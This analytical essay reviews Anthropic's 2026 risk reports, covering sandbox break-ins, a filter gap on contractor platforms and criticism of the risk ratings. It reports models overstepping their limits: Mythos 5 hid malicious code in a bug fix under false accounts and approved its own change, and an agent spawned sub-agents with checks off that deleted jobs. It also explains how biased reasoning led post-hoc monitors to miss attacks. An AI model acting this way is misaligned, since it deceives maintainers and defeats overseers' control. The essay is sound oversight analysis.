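- Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular notice unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outgoing traffic? Did they collect network logs, and who was responsible for reading them?
- When must staff escalate an incident to the company's leadership, and when must they report it to the government and the people affected?

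An investigator could begin to calculate a rate with answers to the first two questions. The fourth incident has since settled part of the first question. The other three questions concern the process. Anthropic said in its July account that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, but somebody could have seen strange traffic without knowing its cause. Casar also observed that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

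### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Claude had been wrong about its surroundings, and its reasoning often described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that assessment in September, after experiments in which staff restarted the models partway through the original runs and edited what the models saw.

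Mythos 5 did worst. When staff made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown the same computer output without the preceding run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most of the repeated runs.

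Claude was not simply misinformed, so a risk estimate should not assume that accurate instructions would remove most of the danger. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures carry over to the real world. Until it knows, a cautious estimate should assume that a model with an impossible task will often use an open connection. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how often the connection is open.

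Biased reasoning can also defeat monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same false argument can lead the model to attack and the monitor to ignore the attack. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

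### The ratings in February and August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February was the first under the current version of its scaling policy. The second, published on 14 August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. Both rate the risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at one company affects the ratings only as evidence of something worse.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
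| Misaligned models with access to important systems (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (since corrected to low) | Low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

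These ratings are hard to compare. In February, Anthropic rated three of the four dangers "very low" but then summarized the risk as "low" for all four. According to ai.rud.is, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although the February table lists it as "very low".

Anthropic did use a number for severity. In February it was mainly concerned with sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, but it gave no figure for how likely such sabotage was.

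A rating can also stay the same because the definition behind it has changed. The threshold for new types of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but an investigator who compared only the two ratings would miss the change.

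### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic attributed the increase in its risk rating to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it also had more capable models by August. Its February analysis centred on Opus 4.6, and by 15 July it had Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable. Anthropic did not cite these models' capabilities as a reason for the increase, and thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" for them.

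ai.rud.is traces the change mainly to UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed. In the most serious case, the model registered accounts under false pretences and hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. It then used a second account to approve its own change. By Anthropic's account, then, the rise came from new evidence and the uncertainty it created. The new models matter indirectly, because Mythos 5 produced much of that evidence.

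AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July, after the date the August rating applies to. Anthropic was still right to use the results, because the models' tendencies on 15 July were the same whether or not anybody had observed them. Later evidence can therefore improve the estimate for that date, though it can't show that an estimate made on 15 July was careless.

People inside Anthropic disagreed about the decision. The company had asked a copy of Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal records, and it published the model's comments. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that senior people had argued both ways about the rating. It also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", a criticism Anthropic accepted as fair. A Claude model's review of Claude models is still no substitute for an outside review.

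Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agrees with the "low" rating but thinks Anthropic's own argument required it. The August report divides misalignment risk into parts and rates one of them, the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to be dangerous, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk couldn't have been rated "very low", whatever happened in the tests.

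He also disputes the claim that Anthropic would detect dangerous behaviour in time, since it didn't notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. ai.rud.is adds that Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred. If the monitors select whole runs, they had about a 1.4% chance of checking any of the seven runs in the four incidents. If they select single exchanges, they would have an 86% chance of checking at least one in a run of 1,000, but that exchange might look harmless.

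Another incident in the August report raises the same doubt. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion revealed the problem, because monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the new agents. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Such process failures weaken the case for a "very low" rating, though Anthropic did not cite them as its reason for raising the rating.

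### Eleven months without filters

The correction to the February report has a simpler cause. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but for many of them the checks were not good enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

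A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic therefore lost the filters and the evidence that they were off, as can happen when a sandbox and its monitoring share a server.

Staff later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people were supposed to ask for dangerous material. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

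This is fairly good evidence that the gap did no harm. If the check would have caught all misuse, none of the 50,000 contractors misused the models, and by the rule of three the rate for similar contractors is probably below 1 in 17,000. But the check may have missed cases, and those contractors were a poor sample of the people who would have applied if the gap had been widely known. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

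Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were short, and that real help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations.

Anthropic raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low", although there was no known harm. This was the right way to treat a lucky outcome, because the risk had been higher than declared from the day the report came out. In February, Anthropic had counted the filters among its safeguards and, as it now admits, had not considered the contractor platforms at all.

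Anthropic acknowledges that the discovery also made other hidden gaps seem more likely. That same month, it learned of another gap on the contractor platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

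The correction for weapons came from a process failure, while the change for misalignment came mostly from new evidence about the models. For automated research, the models had become too capable for the tests. Anthropic's clearest measures no longer detect improvement, so they can't show how far its models are from a dangerous level.

### A correct rating with a weak argument

The February rating for automated research had drawn criticism before Anthropic revised it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but concluded that the report did not give enough evidence to show it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

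Most of Anthropic's tests were already too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the chance was 40%, which is too high to call very low.

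Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, and then wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that the survey would help determine whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have influenced their answers.

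Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate research. METR's more basic objection was that the danger doesn't require full automation. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field. Its main suggestions for improving the survey would take little effort, such as asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and offering an answer below 1%. If Anthropic had kept the same survey for a stronger model, the rating could have become wrong without anybody noticing.

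### Which verdicts fit

No model left its environment, so the filter gap was not a containment failure. The same verdicts still apply because they concern the estimate and the safeguards it was based on.

| Verdict | Break-ins during tests | Filter gap |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-for failure | No. Anthropic had declared no tolerance for break-ins of this size. | No. The February rating assumed better protection than existed. |
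| Sound estimate overtaken by new information | No. The fault was present before the tests began. | No. The gap was nine months old when the February report came out. |
| False assumption | Yes. Anthropic believed the environments had no internet access. | Yes. Anthropic believed the filters covered the relevant traffic. |
| Omitted path | Yes. Its security work had overlooked outside partners' tests. | Yes. The February report did not consider the contractor platforms. |
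| Safeguard absent | Yes. The network isolation was missing. | Yes. The filters and their records were both off. |
| Warning ignored | Cannot be determined. | Cannot be determined. |
| Tolerance set too loosely | Cannot be determined, because Anthropic had not set one. | Cannot be determined, because "very low" has no defined limit. |

"False assumption" best describes the break-ins. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Testing the connection before the first run would have revealed the fault without anyone having to foresee how Claude would use PyPI, and competent developers could be expected to run such a test. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under supervision, and to confirm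 that each task is solvable.

The case against Anthropic is weaker in one respect than the case against OpenAI, because Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found signs of internet access. OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet before the July attack and let the work continue. That comparison could change if the network logs Casar asked about show that somebody noticed the traffic earlier. Anthropic had already seen signs of recklessness in its models, such as Mythos Preview searching a computer's running processes for passwords. This was a reason to check the sandboxes more carefully, but it did not suggest that one of them was open to the internet.

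The filter gap was mostly a case of an "omitted path." Anthropic's list of safeguards was accurate for its public products, but nobody had asked whether the same models were available anywhere else. Listing every route to each model, and regularly testing that the filters block a harmless sample request on each route, could have exposed the gap within days. To decide whether staff ignored a warning, an investigator would need to know who turned on the setting, who else knew about it, and whether anyone questioned the missing records before April.
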